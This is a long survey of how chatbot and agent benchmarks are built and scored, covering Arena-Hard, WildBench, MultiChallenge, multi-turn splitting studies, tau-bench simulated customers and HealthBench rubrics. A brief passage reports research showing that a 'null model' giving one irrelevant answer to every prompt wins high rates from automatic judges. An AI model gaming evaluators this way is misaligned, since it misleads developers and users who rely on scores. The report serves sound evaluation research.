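| Measure | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with Arena | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Brier score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Spearman correlation with Arena | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Kendall's tau with Arena | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

MT-Bench has almost the same Spearman correlation as the others but separates only about 43 of the 190 model pairs, compared with 166 for Arena-Hard. Someone choosing between two similar models would learn very little from it.

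The agreement figures can't follow the published definition. Under that definition, every pair that Arena-Hard fails to separate counts as zero, so its agreement can't exceed its separability of 87.4%, but the table lists 90.9%. MT-Bench's agreement is also higher than its separability. The figures would make sense if the average covered only the pairs that Arena separates. In that case, 90.9% is still a good result, but it leaves out the close pairs.

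Arena-Hard's best-known result is a 98.6% correlation with human rankings, measured with style control applied to both Arena-Hard and Arena and with the Arena ranking limited to hard English prompts. Without style control, the correlation is 93.2%, and it varies with the judge model. It fell to 77.0% with Claude 3 Opus as judge and to 70.5% with Llama 3 70B. Combining GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges raised it to 96.5%.

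To test whether selecting prompts helped, Li and colleagues applied their method to another collection of user conversations, WildChat, and compared 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones. Model rankings from the selected prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with Arena's, compared with 0.46 for the random prompts. The random prompts still separated 75.6% of the model pairs, often in a different order from Arena, so noise is an unlikely explanation for the lower correlation. Either the judge is unreliable on simple requests, or the best models for hard requests are not the best ones for ordinary requests. The experiment can't rule out the second possibility, which would matter a great deal to ordinary users.

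A fixed baseline also goes out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists 72 models on the first version, led by OpenAI's o1-mini with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 would mean equal to the baseline. As more models beat the baseline easily, their scores become harder to tell apart. The second version is less technical, with separate scores for hard prompts and creative writing. Its baseline appears to be o3-mini, which scores exactly 50 in Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*.

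### WildChat and WildBench

WildChat is a public collection of conversations with chatbots. To gather them, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on the website Hugging Face, with no account required, to anyone who agreed to let them record and publish the chats. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected 1,039,785 conversations for the public dataset from 204,736 IP addresses. They held back another 14,743 for WildBench so that developers couldn't train on them.

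About 22% of the conversations came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China. In a sample of 1,000, 62% of the opening requests asked for help with writing, and only 7% were about code. The requests are real, but people who seek out a free, anonymous chatbot are not typical users. Automatic filters flagged more than 10% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content.

Lin and colleagues turned the reserved conversations into a benchmark. They removed very short and very long requests, toxic or non-English conversations, near-duplicates and conversations of more than five turns, and kept only one conversation per device. Three models then rated the difficulty of each task, and the team dropped those that all three rated easy. From the rest they drew 1,500 tasks with roughly the same mix of writing, coding and other categories as WildChat. Human reviewers removed the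 nonsensical ones, leaving 1,024. Some include up to four earlier turns, so the tested model has to continue a conversation that another model began.

Each WildBench task has its own checklist of five to ten questions for the judge, written by GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus and reviewed by people. One user asked for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with ancient Indian historical references. The checklist for that task includes questions about whether the essay is long enough and whether it has the references. A checklist makes the judge look for particular things, but like any rubric, it can leave out something important. For a question about ibuprofen, for example, if neither model thought of kidney damage when writing the checklist and the reviewer missed it too, an answer without that warning could get full marks.

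WildBench has two scores. For WB-Score, the judge grades each answer from 1 to 10, and WildBench rescales the grade so that 5, which is barely acceptable, becomes zero. For WB-Reward, the judge compares the answer with those of three baselines: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and the much weaker Llama 2 70B. An answer earns 1 point if it is much better, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, -0.5 if slightly worse and -1 if much worse. If the slightly better answer is longer than the other by more than a set number of characters, the result becomes a tie.

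For six top models, Lin and colleagues report Pearson correlations with Arena of 0.98 for WB-Reward, 0.95 for WB-Score, 0.91 for Arena-Hard and 0.89 for the corrected AlpacaEval. Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves instead of the ranks. With only six data points, a correlation of 0.91 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.37 to 0.99, so the order of the three benchmarks could easily be due to chance. Over all 14 models, WB-Reward still leads with 0.98, but the corrected AlpacaEval (0.95) overtakes WB-Score (0.94).

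### What a high correlation with Arena shows

The 14 models in that comparison ranged from Gemma 2B, with 980 points on Arena, to GPT-4 Turbo, with 1251. With a gap of 271 points, GPT-4 Turbo should win 83% of decisive votes between the two, and almost any sensible test would rank them correctly. Even the average length of a model's answers correlated at 0.55 with its Arena score.

A small calculation shows how much a high rank correlation can hide. For n models, the Spearman correlation is

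ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose a test ranks 38 models exactly as Arena does, except that it puts the top ten in reverse order. The sum of the squared differences is 330, and ρ is 1 − 1,980/54,834, or 0.96. So a test could be wrong about every pair among the ten best models and still have a better correlation than AlpacaEval had before its correction. AlpacaEval's actual errors need not be at the top, but the correlation alone can't tell us where they are.

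Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval did make such errors. Llama 3 70B scored higher than Claude 3 Sonnet on Arena (1213 to 1187) but lower on Arena-Hard (41.1 to 46.8) and very slightly lower on the corrected AlpacaEval.

The correlation also depends on which models and which Arena ranking the researchers choose. Length-corrected AlpacaEval had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 in its developers' comparison, but 0.92 in the other two. In Lin and colleagues' data, the length correction lowered the correlation from 0.96 to 0.92.

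A test that matched Arena perfectly would also have Arena's faults. If voters prefer a confident, friendly answer that leaves out a medical warning, a judge that shares this preference will raise the test's correlation with Arena, and one that penalizes the omission may lower it. Developers also used Arena to choose between designs for these tests. Lin and colleagues set their margin for ties at 500 characters because that gave the best match, and justified their checklists by showing that these raised the correlation from 0.905 to 0.925. Such choices build voters' preferences into the test. Arena-Hard is even more closely tied to Arena because its prompts come from there, which may be why training on Arena data more than doubled a model's Arena-Hard win rate in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

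A high correlation is therefore good evidence that a test can sort models into broad classes by how much people like their answers. It is weak evidence that the test can rank models people like about equally, and no evidence that the answers are correct.

### How many prompts a model-judged test needs

Close rivals raise the question of sample size. Miller's formulas cover the luck of the draw in choosing prompts, but a model-judged test has a second source of error, because a judge may have a particular liking for one model's answers. More prompts don't reduce this error, since the same judge grades them all. For a test with one judge and n prompts, Anand's formula for the smallest difference between two models that the test can reliably detect comes down to

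1.96 × √(2 × (a/n + b))

where a is the variance that averages out over prompts and b is the variance due to the judge's liking for particular models. To estimate these for pairwise comparison, Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with GPT-4o mini on 24 prompts, in both orders. In the final analysis b was 0.0011, and the reported results imply that a is about 0.11. The table gives the detectable difference in percentage points of win rate. In the last column b is zero, which is appropriate if the claim concerns only the one judge in the test.

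| Prompts | If the result should hold for other judges | If it concerns this judge only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19.1 | 17 |
| 500 (as in Arena-Hard) | 10.1 | 4 |
| 805 (as in AlpacaEval) | 9.8 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 9.4 | 2 |

Anand collected 53 improvements in win rate from published papers. The median improvement was 7.0 points, and 70% were too small to detect at the benchmarks' usual sizes. The 70% figure depends on the stricter of the two standards, which accounts for differences between judges. With 500 prompts and a fixed judge, a difference of 7 points is more than noise, but it may show only that this judge rates the new model higher. Adding a second judge would help check this and would lower the smallest detectable difference at 500 prompts from 10.1 to 7.5 points, which a single judge could not achieve with any number of extra prompts.

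The estimate of b is uncertain because it comes from four judges and 11 usable systems. When Anand analyzed the two orders separately, b was only 0.0003 in one and 0.0008 in the other. The prompts and judges also differed from those of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, so the limits are rough guides for these tests.

Even by the figures in the more generous column, closely matched models are hard to tell apart. Wizwand lists DeepSeek R1 at 57.4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 54.2 on the second version of Arena-Hard, a gap too small to establish with 500 prompts. Detecting a 2-point difference, about the gap between Arena's first and tenth text models, would take about 2,000 prompts with a fixed judge.

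Grading answers one at a time is even less precise. When Anand's judges scored answers from 0 to 5 with a general rubric, a single judge put neighboring systems in the top ten in the wrong order 45–49% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. But those neighbors differed by only about 0.01 points, so a user would hardly notice the difference. On MT-Bench prompts, however, replacing the general rubric with the benchmark's own instructions, scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed for a reliable ranking from 18 to 3. WildBench's checklists might have a similar effect, but Anand didn't test them.

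Anand found that differences between ten leading models of 2026 explained 15.7% of the variation in grades on Arena-Hard prompts but only 2.8% on MT-Bench prompts. The exact Arena-Hard figure is uncertain because it comes from just 17 prompts, but the result supports Li and colleagues' idea that demanding prompts separate strong models better.

### Cheating, and which tests are still in use

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt can obtain high win rates on automatic tests like these. In *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval*, one of the researchers, xszheng2020 (2024), asked to add the model to the AlpacaEval leaderboard. Yann Dubois, who maintains the leaderboard, would normally have rejected such an entry, but he saw some value in warning people and accepted it on condition that its name included "adversarial".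 The label identifies only this entry, so anyone who wants to trust a surprising win rate from an unknown developer still has to read some of the answers.

AlpacaEval is no longer a useful guide to current models. Its official leaderboard was last updated on December 27, 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*. Researchers still use its prompts, as Anand did. Arena-Hard is more current in its second version, which has results from January 2026 on Wizwand and is included in NVIDIA's evaluation toolkit, NeMo Skills. WildBench is now used mainly as part of HELM Capabilities, whose maintainers have stopped active development.

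Researchers have kept using WildChat for longer than WildBench, the benchmark built from it. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used 100,000 English conversations from WildChat to study how chatbots go wrong, and other researchers have used the dataset to forecast misbehavior. A newer release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in traffic in the later months and used only conversations from before September 2024. Anyone building a new benchmark from the later data would first have to work out which requests came from people.

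## MultiChallenge and tests of longer conversations

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval grade a single answer, and MT-Bench grades two. Conversations with chatbots often run longer, and a good answer may depend on something the user wrote much earlier. Suppose the woman with the ibuprofen question mentions her blood pressure tablets in her first message, talks about other things, and then asks what she can take for a blocked nose. The model should warn her that some decongestants raise blood pressure, even though she hasn't mentioned the tablets again.

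### Fixed, scripted and simulated conversations

An evaluator who wants to test this has to decide who writes the rest of the conversation.

| Design | User's messages | Earlier replies | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed history | Written in advance | Written in advance, often by other models | Whether the model uses earlier information in its next answer | Whether it would have asked for that information, or recovered from its own mistakes |
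| Scripted user | Written in advance | Written by the tested model | Whether the model's own mistakes carry over | How it deals with a user who answers its questions or objects |
| Simulated user | Written by another model during the conversation | Written by the tested model | Whether the model asks for what is missing and corrects itself | How it would do with people, unless the simulated user behaves like them |

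With a fixed conversation history, every model writes one answer to the same text, so the comparison is even and takes little compute. With a scripted user, as in MT-Bench, the next message stays the same even if the model has just asked a question. A simulated user can answer the question, but the score then depends partly on how that user behaves.

Fixed histories are common in multi-turn tests. The toolkit *UniDial-EvalKit* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) runs seven such tests in one format, and only one, Multi-IF, puts the model's own replies into the history. The other six therefore can't show whether a model's early mistake spoils its later answers.

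An interactive test can also show whether a model can recover from its mistakes. In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues had one model write a program while an "interviewer" model, which had access to a correct solution, gave it hints. With the hints, models fixed errors that would have counted as final failures in an ordinary test. But few users could give such good hints, since one published example names the function, the dataset and the settings that the program should use.

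### MultiChallenge

Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, used 273 fixed histories of up to ten turns. Each ends with a user message that the tested model has to answer. They cover four kinds of challenge:

| Challenge | Conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 69 | The user is planning a children's film festival and rules out films with a UK rating of 15 or 18. Later the user asks for historical films. |
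| Inference memory | 113 | The user mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy while looking for a restaurant, and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her. |
| Reliable versioned editing | 41 | The user changes a schedule several times and then wants to return to an earlier version. |
| Self-coherence | 50 | The model has told the user to register an e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi. The user later suggests that the only step left is to choose a book. |

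In the self-coherence example, most of the leading models agreed with the user and forgot about the registration.

Language models wrote the first drafts of the conversations. One model planned a conversation that might cause a chatbot to make a mistake, a second played the user, and a third, picked at random from six leading models, replied as the chatbot. The planner kept changing its strategy until the chatbot made a mistake, and the program discarded conversations without one. Trained annotators then edited or rejected the drafts, and two layers of reviewers checked the result. Editing a draft took 74 minutes on average, compared with 154 minutes for writing a conversation from scratch.

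The annotators kept only conversations on which at least three of the six models failed, so the models' average pass rate on the answers used for selection can't exceed 50%. In the published results, which were graded by people, the six models averaged 23%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 41.4%, followed by o1-preview with 37.2%, Gemini 1.5 Pro with 20.0%, Llama 3.1 405B with 14.9%, Mistral Large with 14.6% and GPT-4o with 12.5%. These figures describe conversations picked for their difficulty, so they don't mean that Claude failed in most ordinary conversations. The selection also puts the six models at a disadvantage against models that weren't used in it.

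Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found no visible trend in MultiChallenge scores as the number of turns grew. They suspect that the difficulty comes from working out which earlier details matter.

### One question per conversation

A model judge that read the whole conversation and a description of what to look for agreed with human graders only 37% of the time. The human graders failed about 77% of the answers, so a judge that failed every answer would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. The model judge must have passed many bad answers, probably because it missed the same details as the models it was grading.

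Sirdeshmukh and colleagues therefore had the annotators write a yes-or-no question for each conversation. For the nut allergy, the question is whether any of the recipes contains nuts. The judge sees only this question and the final answer, and agreement rose to 94%. With the pass rates above, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83. The annotator has already done the difficult part, noticing that the allergy matters. But the judge checks nothing else, so an unusable recipe would pass if it contained no nuts.

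Many evaluators want a judge that can read a whole conversation. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations about the same document. A model had planted one flaw in one of the two, such as a reply that contradicts an earlier one or forgets an instruction. The judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and identifies which of seven types of flaw it contains. If the conversation had five replies, random guessing would succeed about once in 70 tries.

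The best and worst judges differed by nearly 1,200 points on a scale like Arena's. With that gap, the best judge would solve 97% of pairs so hard that the worst judge solves only 3% of them, so the choice of judge matters a great deal for long conversations. However, the test is synthetic, and real conversations don't come with exactly one flaw.

### MultiChallenge scores since 2025

In February 2026, Scale AI changed the judge to Gemini 2.5 Pro and revised 54 of the conversations or their questions. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) reported that the changes raised the judge's agreement with human graders by more than five percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro led at the time with 65.7%, just ahead of two versions of GPT-5, and Gupta and Siegel wondered whether it might be hard to score much above 66%. Scale Labs, the company's leaderboard site, now lists higher scores, including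 82.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 78.7% for Gemini 4 Argon and 75.5% for Muse Spark.

The 2025 and 2026 scores are not strictly comparable, but the revised conversations make up only a fifth of the test and the best score has doubled, so most of the gain probably reflects better models. Some of it could come from training on the conversations, which are public. Versioned editing was the hardest challenge in the March 2026 results, with an average of about 38.5% and a best score of 57.5%. It has the fewest conversations but counts for a quarter of the total score, which is the plain average of the four categories.

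Small gaps on the leaderboard deserve little attention. An earlier ranking on Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* page gives Kimi K2.5 a score of 61.4% with a margin of 0.5 points. With 273 conversations, Miller's formula gives a margin of about 5.8 points. The published margin must leave out the uncertainty from the choice of conversations, and it may cover only differences between runs. The site still uses these margins to rank models, and it puts Claude Opus 4.5, with 59.0%, five ranks below Kimi for a difference equivalent to about seven conversations.

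### Splitting one instruction over several messages

MultiChallenge can't show how much worse a model does in a conversation than in a single message, because it has no single-message version of the same tasks. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 600 instructions from existing benchmarks. The tasks were writing Python code, querying a database, calling software functions, solving arithmetic problems, describing a table and summarizing documents.

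In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so it takes five hours. Laban and colleagues split the problem into five pieces. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. After each reply, it reveals one more piece, such as the rate of melting, reworded to fit the conversation. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the user has nothing left to reveal. The model can therefore make several attempts, which should help it.

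The experiment compared this with other ways of giving the same information:

- The full instruction in one message.
- All the pieces in one message, as a list. This checks whether the splitting itself lost information.
- The split conversation, followed by a last message that repeats every piece.
- A split conversation in which every message also repeats the earlier pieces.

The experiment ran fifteen models ten times per instruction in each of the first two conditions and in the split conversation, producing more than 200,000 conversations. With the list, scores averaged 95% of those with the full instruction, so little information had been lost. In the split conversations, scores fell by an average of 39% in relative terms. GPT-4.1's score, for example, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 96.6 to 72.6 on code. In a smaller experiment with two models, scores fell even when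 the instruction was split across only two messages.

### Lost ability or unreliability?

Laban and colleagues divided the fall into a loss of aptitude and a rise in unreliability. For each instruction, aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly the model's best result, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. From the full to the split condition, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. In split conversations, the gap between a good and a bad run on the same instruction averaged about 50 points.

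Aptitude and unreliability need careful interpretation on the four of six tasks where answers are graded only as right or wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the full instruction, but in only five of ten when the instruction is split. Its average falls from 100 to 50, while its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. With the usual way of calculating percentiles, those aptitude and unreliability scores would be the same for any number of successes from two to eight. A model can thus lose most of its chance of success with no drop in measured aptitude. The finding means that models could still solve most of the problems some of the time, but a user's single attempt may still fail.

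Making the models less random didn't solve the problem. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points with full instructions, but it stayed at around 30 in split conversations, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Judging from the logs, this was probably because models tended to answer before they had all the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong answers.

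The condition with a final reminder supports this explanation. On the four right-or-wrong tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 in split conversations, 76.6 when the last message repeated everything, and 90.9 when it got the list of pieces with no earlier conversation. The last message contained the same facts in the last two conditions, so the earlier conversation seems to have lowered the score by about 14 points.

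### Objections and tests of newer models

Real users rarely give information one fact at a time. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that 36.4% of later user messages in logs of real conversations could be answered without any of the earlier ones. They call the split-instruction design narrow because it leaves out such messages and changes of topic. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) adds that the pieces can come in an illogical order, for instance when a user changes a variable before defining it.

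The simulated user also introduces variation. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which used the same method for questions that require a document search, GPT-4o-mini worded one clue 11 different ways across 15 conversations. Two models that take the same test may therefore read different messages.

Laban and colleagues agree that their conversations are not typical, but they think losses in real conversations are larger, because their simulated user eventually supplies every fact and never goes off topic. However, a real user can tell the model that it has misunderstood. The 39% loss is best read as the effect of one particular way of talking to a model, and the comparison with the list is strong evidence that the effect is real.

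Newer models still lose accuracy in longer conversations. Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10–20%.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. How much scores fell depended on both the task and the model, and the models with the best scores on full instructions did not always have the smallest drops. In about a third of the 2,989 cases with both scores, the split conversation turned a right answer into a wrong one or lowered the score by at least a tenth of the scale.

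They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies caused the fall in scores. They replayed each conversation with the same user messages but replaced all the earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". This raised scores by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also replaced single replies in a sample of 237 conversations that had gone badly. At least one replacement improved the outcome in 64% of these conversations, though most replacements changed nothing. A model's earlier replies can make a conversation go badly, but they probably explain only a small part of the average fall.

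Training can also reduce the weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five small models to hold off answering until they had the facts, using their own answers to full instructions as examples. This largely closed the gap. The paper notes that each task has only about 100 test instructions, which makes small differences hard to measure.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found a similar pattern without artificial splitting, using real patients' medical questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 points out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on later ones, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may be harder, and the figures don't separate this from the effect of the conversation. Either way, a score for first answers would overstate the quality of the later answers that the woman with the blocked nose would get.

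### tau-bench and its simulated customers

Tau-bench uses simulated customers to test customer service agents, which are models that use software tools to take actions. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each simulated customer gets a written goal that the agent can't see, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle under certain conditions. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's rules and make the right changes in a database.

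A program, not a judge reading the conversation, grades each attempt. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lost in Simulation* that an attempt succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. An agent's politeness doesn't affect the grade, but an agent fails if it solves the problem in an acceptable way that the task's author hadn't foreseen.

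Customers need an agent that works every time, so tau-bench also reports pass^k, the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. This is much stricter than pass@k, which requires only one success. Seshadri and colleagues ran the shop tasks five times with GPT-4o, then picked 18 of them, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. The average success rate on these 18 tasks is 50%, but the agent succeeded all five times on only three of them, or 17%. If every task had been equally hard, the figure would have been about 3% (0.5⁵). Agents tend to be reliable on some tasks and usually fail at others, so pass^k can't be worked out from the average alone.

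### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, and reached 77.8% with some of them.

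Differences in the transcripts may explain this. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people were polite in 15% of theirs. Simulated customers also tended to give their names, order numbers and other details all at once, while people waited for the agent to ask. People were more likely to complain when something went wrong.

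Using a stronger model doesn't reliably fix this. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best simulated user, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5.1. In a small trial, telling GPT-5-mini how real customers behave lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

Which model simulates the user also affects the result. In Seshadri and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, acting as the agent, succeeded in 67.0% of the shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

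They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the 18 selected tasks. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. Some of this difference is expected, because a task that fails five times out of five through bad luck will usually go better the next time. On tasks where the agent had succeeded three times out of five, the rate fell from 60% to 39.0% with people, which luck doesn't explain.

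A single simulated customer also hides differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 participants in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

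People and the database check often disagreed about success too. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants rated as successful 70.6% of the attempts that failed the check, and rated 33% of those that passed as failed or only partly successful. Either judgment can be wrong, because a customer can't see that the agent entered the wrong booking, and the check doesn't distinguish a correct refusal from a task left undone.

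These studies show that success rates with simulated users can differ greatly from those with real people. They don't show whether simulated users also rank agents incorrectly, because each study tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents widely with simulated users, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. The medical trial with real users raises the same doubt about simulated patients.

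### From single answers to whole conversations

A test that grades every answer in a conversation has to combine the grades into one score, and the method can greatly change the result. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of giving a good answer at each of ten turns, and the turns are independent. Averaging the grades gives an expected score of 95%, but the chance that all ten answers are good is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

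| Chance of a good answer | All good in 5 answers | All good in 10 | All good in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

In practice, mistakes are rarely independent. If 95% of a model's answers are good and each conversation has ten answers, the share of flawless conversations can be anywhere from 50%, when no conversation has more than one bad answer, to 95%, when all the bad answers fall in the same few conversations. Test results should therefore include both the share of good answers and the share of flawless conversations.

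*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) did this for long answers with many requirements. Its 209 Chinese conversations have 12 to 76 turns. In one, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and, dozens of turns later, asks for flowers that are easy to keep at home. An answer that recommends lilies, which are poisonous to cats, gets no points. GPT-5.5 came first of 22 model configurations both with and without partial credit, but only 41.1% of its answers met every requirement. The tasks average about 30 requirements, so an answer can meet nearly all of them and still fail when there is no partial credit.

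By default, UniDial-EvalKit scores a conversation by its worst turn, on the grounds that one failure can spoil the whole. Even so, some of its tests hardly distinguish between current models. On MT-Bench-101, which extends the idea of MT-Bench to 1,388 conversations of about six messages each, five recent models scored between 85.5% and 93.6%. Jia and colleagues calculate a discriminability score for each test, which matches the standard deviation of the five models' scores divided by their mean. This score was 0.03 for MT-Bench-101 and 0.09 for MathChat, a test of mathematical conversations, compared with 0.43 for Multi-IF, which tests whether models keep following instructions.

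A low value means that better models have little room left to stand out, though the differences between models can still be real. With 1,388 conversations, a gap of eight points is well outside the margin of error. A high value isn't always a good sign. Jia and colleagues cut off most answers at 1,024 tokens, and models that reason at length may have run out of space. On Multi-IF, where GLM-5 scored 26% and Qwen3-Max-Thinking 69%, some of the spread may therefore reflect how briefly a model answers instead of how well it follows instructions.

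## HealthBench and a trial with real users

Doctors are the obvious people to write the rubric that the ibuprofen question needs. HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that the tested model has to answer. A model judge grades the answer against criteria that physicians wrote. Researchers at Oxford ran a randomized trial of what happens when members of the public ask language models about medical problems. The trial didn't use HealthBench, but its results bear on how much a test of single answers can predict.

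### 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria

HealthBench's conversations imitate real ones with patients and clinicians, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that they cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI produced them through synthetic generation and through people deliberately trying to make models fail, and selected them for difficulty. A HealthBench score therefore can't show how often a model goes wrong on the health questions people usually ask.

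OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, about ten per conversation, each worth between −10 and +10 points. The UK AI Security Institute maintains its own version of the test, whose documentation, Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, gives the share of each kind of criterion. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Kind of criterion | Share | What it might reward in the ibuprofen case |
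|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 39% | Mentioning the kidneys as well as the blood pressure |
| Accuracy | 33% | Stating correctly that ibuprofen can weaken the tablet's effect |
| Context awareness | 16% | Asking which tablet the doctor prescribed |
| Communication quality | 8% | Using words that a person without medical training understands |
| Instruction following | 4% | Answering the question of whether she can take both |

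### From criteria to a score

The judge reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the answer meets the criterion. The score for the answer is

score = (points of all the criteria it meets) / (sum of all the positive points available)

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinician whose hemophilia patient is bleeding into a joint. The patient has received clotting factor, but their blood pressure keeps falling. The tested answer recommended fluids and more clotting factor, but gave no dose and didn't tell the clinician to call for help.

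| Criterion | Points | Met? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, so the score is −0.12. An opening sentence telling the clinician to call the emergency team would have raised the score to 17/25, or 0.68, because one criterion rewards that advice and another penalizes its absence.

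Points earned on some criteria can also offset penalties on others. In an invented example from the Inspect Evals documentation, a woman with diabetes asks about starting insulin. The four positive criteria add up to 22 points, and making up clinical information subtracts 8. An answer that met all four but also made something up would score 14/22, or 0.64, which is higher than the average for OpenAI's o3 on the whole test. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses thresholds to prevent this offsetting.

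A model's HealthBench score is its mean score over all conversations, with a negative mean counted as zero. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a slightly different method, which sets each negative score to zero before averaging. For two answers that score 0.60 and −0.12, the usual method gives 0.24 and theirs gives 0.30. They report a score of 0.68 for DR. INFO, their company's medical assistant, on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult conversations. They compare this with a published score of 0.46 for GPT-5. If they scored DR. INFO as they describe, some of its lead may come from the difference in scoring method.

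### The worst of several answers

A patient who asks once may get the worst answer a model is likely to give, so HealthBench also has a score called worst-at-k, the expected lowest score among k answers to the same message. If four answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, their mean is 0.70. There are six ways to pick two of the four, and the lower score is 0.8 in three of them and 0.3 in the other three, so worst-at-2 is 0.55, while worst-at-4 is 0.3.

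*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applied the same worst-at-k score to another medical test, with ten answers to each of 60 cases. By k = 10, the specialized model MedGPT had lost about a third of its score, while Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B had lost two-thirds. Inconsistent grading can cause part of such a drop. If a judge gives the same answer 0.8 one time and 0.6 the next, worst-at-k uses the 0.6, and the model looks less reliable than it is.

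### Did the judge agree with physicians?

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge. To check its grading, the company had 186 physicians grade answers against 34 "consensus" criteria, which physicians had validated as important. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyzed the resulting 60,896 verdicts. They cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, an answer and a criterion. Of these cases, 94% had exactly two graders.

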